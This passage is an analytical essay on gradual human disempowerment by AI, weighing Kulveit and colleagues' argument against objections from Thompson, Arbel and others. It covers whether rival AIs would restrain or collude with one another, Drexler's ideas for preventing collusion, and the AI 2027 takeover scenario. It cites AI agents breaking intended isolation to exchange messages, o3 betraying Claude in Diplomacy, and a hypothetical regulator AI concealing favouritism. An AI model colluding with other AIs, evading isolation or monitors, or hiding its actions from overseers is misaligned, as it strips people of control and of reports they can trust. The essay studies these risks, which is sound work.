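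Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove this dependence. A firm that lets AI make decisions without human approval can act faster and at lower cost than one that insists on review. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals, and firms and countries that hold out lose ground. People will also turn to AI for art, advice and company if they find it cheaper or more patient. Some of the change may come before AI can replace anyone, because people stop training for work they expect machines to take over. In the hypothetical case, the country could run short of bank examiners because students had stopped choosing the profession, even if the regulator had never dismissed one.

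Institutions that keep human review fall behind faster when dropping it brings a larger advantage. Suppose two banks start out the same size. One keeps human review and grows by 4 percent a year, and the other drops it and grows by 6 percent. After 35 years, the first bank's share of their combined business has fallen from a half to about a third. If the other bank grew by 24 percent a year, the same fall would take less than four years. The argument is weaker for courts, because they don't have competitors that can take their cases. But a court with a growing backlog and a fixed budget would still face pressure to let AI do more of the work.

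No outside party has captured any of these institutions, and each AI may be doing exactly what its users asked for. The protective argument's first condition, that some institutions remain uncaptured, would technically still hold, but it would no longer guarantee, as intended, that somebody would defend the public's interest.

### How the pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the state would restrain the economy, or that voters and the press would restrain the state. One is that the connections that let one part of society correct another also let it do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence governments and public attitudes. If AI made companies richer and less dependent on people, they could use the same channels to weaken labour laws or make objections to AI seem old-fashioned.

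Using one part of society to repair another can also weaken the part doing the repair. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would be better off, but the government would depend much less on taxing their earnings. If taxes on earnings supply 70 percent of its revenue, a tax strike by people who pay half of those taxes costs it 35 percent. If they supply 10 percent, the same strike costs it 5 percent. The government could also cut off the income people live on. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which can often ignore their citizens.

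They also expect the incentive to replace people to arise everywhere at once. This makes the problem another common-cause failure, but the shared weakness is the incentive rather than a flaw in the AI. Ministries, newspapers and banks could each cut their human staff for sound reasons, without copying one another or using the same system, so buying AI from different suppliers would not help.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because each limit means giving up some of AI's benefits, and countries that accept it may fall behind those that don't. AI companies' safety promises have already come under similar pressure.

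### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Some critics think people will keep a valuable role. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues from comparative advantage that even an AI that is better than people at everything would gain by leaving routine production to them, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. This is a reason to expect trade, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people could have jobs and still be unable to afford food. Working on an AI's terms would also give people less influence than they have as workers whom firms and governments cannot do without.

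Others reply that people will keep the vote. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that elected governments could tax companies run by AIs, share out the money and ban AI from critical sectors. They add that the profits from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. That is a fair challenge to opponents of their proposal, but it doesn't answer the original worry, because Kulveit and colleagues say that taxing AI and paying everyone an income would make governments less dependent on citizens.

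So the dispute depends partly on whether elections still constrain a government that could manage without its voters. The record of oil-rich states is mixed. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed democratic, although it already had strong institutions and most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes. Its example is encouraging for countries that have such institutions before AI arrives, but no country has yet tried to maintain them after most of its people stopped working.

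Another reply is that using AI for many tasks is very different from being governed by it. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a report that he wanted people to surrender decisions to AI. In a statement quoted in thezvi, he said that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", and distinguished this from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, about which his view was mixed. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but the hypothetical regulator's system lies between them. It began by flagging errors and ended by recommending fines, and nobody decided to let it govern. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described the same drift, saying that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

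### Would rival AIs restrain one another?

If people check less, AI systems might take over some of the checking. Thompson offers the most developed economic case for expecting restraint. He imagines superintelligent AIs too strong for any government to punish. Each dominates its own area, but people can move part of their production to a rival's area. In each period, the local AI can trade with people, skim off a share, or take nearly everything, in which case people leave for good.

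Suppose that the AI gets 10 in the period when it takes nearly everything, 6 in each period of skimming, and 2 in each period after people have left. If it values income in the next period at δ times the same income now, skimming pays when

δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

δ must therefore be at least one half, which means a fairly patient AI restrains itself. If people could move only a little of their production and the AI still got 5 per period after they left, δ would have to be at least 0.8. So the protection weakens as leaving becomes harder.

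Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less than the local one, perhaps because it needs the resource less or is more benevolent. Otherwise, people would gain nothing by moving. He accepts that this protection also disappears if the AIs collude, if one becomes much stronger than the rest, or if people cannot leave. He then argues that even a single all-powerful AI would tax people moderately if it were patient, because ruining them would reduce its future income.

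In this model, the AIs already rule and take a share of what people produce in every period, even when competition works. Thompson argues that a takeover need not end in catastrophe, not that rival AIs would prevent a takeover. The model is more reassuring about institutions that can still switch suppliers and take their records with them.

In Thompson's opening model, governments can still punish an AI, but small harms can go unpunished. A government that weighs each offence separately acts only if the harm is greater than the cost of acting. If each of the regulator's lenient ratings does harm worth 3 and a legal case costs 5, no single rating is worth a case, though ten of them do harm worth 30. The government would have to see the pattern before it could treat the ratings as one offence.

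Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, as a way to give AI systems something to lose. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would have to carry a secure digital certificate, so that investigators could trace the action to the company and its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to obey the law even if they don't care about it, because a fine would leave them with less money and computing power for their goals.

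Critics worry that such a company might behave well only while it was weak. Arbel and colleagues answer that the many other A-corps would profit from trade and legal order, so they would have a reason to stop one that threatened either. This seems plausible for an AI that steals or attacks. But the regulator's AI favours some banks, and the A-corps that borrow from those banks would profit from leaving it alone. The A-corps that lost out might each wait for another to pay for an investigation, as human institutions do.

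The register of certificates looks more useful than the rivalry. An investigator who could trace many small transactions to the same A-corp would be more likely to notice that the favoured banks lend to related companies. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require registration, because they don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, partly because some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They also mention that voters could demand more varied methods of training AI, to prevent a "monoculture of AI goals". Their argument depends on that variety, since A-corps that all had the same goals would have little reason to stop one another.

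Boaz Barak, who argued in 2022 that AI would not take over the world, now puts more emphasis on what people must do to prevent a takeover. According to thezvi, he wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. He thinks that on the current path people would fail and quickly lose control. Success would require a limit on how fast AI advances, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. The plan also requires people to know which systems are well aligned, which is hard if the AIs judging them favour systems like themselves.

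### Would rival AIs make a deal instead?

The usual objection to relying on a balance of power among AIs is that it may not protect people. If AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another, what matters is their combined strength compared with that of people. Two companies can be bitter rivals without their AI systems being rivals too. A war between powerful AIs could also be disastrous for people, whichever side won.

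The argument depends on the AIs' willingness to cooperate. Developers train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may understand and predict one another more easily than they do people. But each would still risk the other taking everything once people were out of the way. In the *Diplomacy* contest described earlier, o3 drew Claude into a coalition and then betrayed it. The game allows only one winner, whereas real AIs might be able to divide what they gained.

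Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that advanced AI systems would not inevitably collude. He thinks people can make collusion difficult by using varied systems, giving them separate roles and limiting how they communicate. A plot is hard to keep secret if any participant might expose it. If 20 systems each have a 5 percent chance of reporting a plot and decide independently, it has only a 36 percent chance of staying secret. If all 20 run the same model and always make the same choice, that chance rises to 95 percent. Similar systems are therefore more likely to keep a plot secret, and they are also less likely to catch mistakes.

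Limits on communication can also fail. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its hacking tests, but they found ways to exchange messages. Those agents all came from one company and were taking the same test, so this is stronger evidence that AI systems are hard to isolate than that rival systems would collude. One AI's accusation against another is also useful only if people believe it. A misaligned system could accuse an honest one, and officials who couldn't check the accusation would have to guess which system to switch off.

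In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the United States and China race to build better AI, and each comes to rely on a misaligned system. The two systems negotiate a peace agreement and jointly design a successor. Both governments expect the successor to enforce the agreement, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. The governments hand over control willingly, but this isn't a takeover without force, because the successor later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

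This scenario is hypothetical, and it requires that both systems be misaligned, that each trust the other to honour the bargain, and that neither government have an independent way to inspect what the systems designed. The last condition is the easiest for people to change, though it would become harder if by then the only experts able to understand the design were other AIs with the same blind spots.

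Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in 2025 that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously more capable while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if AI can design diseases, others can use it to detect and treat them, and that people could have their own AI assistants to help them resist manipulation. He therefore preferred spreading defensive technology widely to letting one supposedly trustworthy group get far ahead.

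His objection is strongest against attacks, which give defenders something to detect and repel. Widely available assistants could also help against a takeover without force. A bank employee might use one to find the pattern in the lenient ratings, and a finance minister might use one to question the regulator's advice. But the assistants must be loyal to their users and able to detect what the regulator's system hides. If one company's model powers both the regulator's system and most of the assistants, giving them to more people would add few independent checks.
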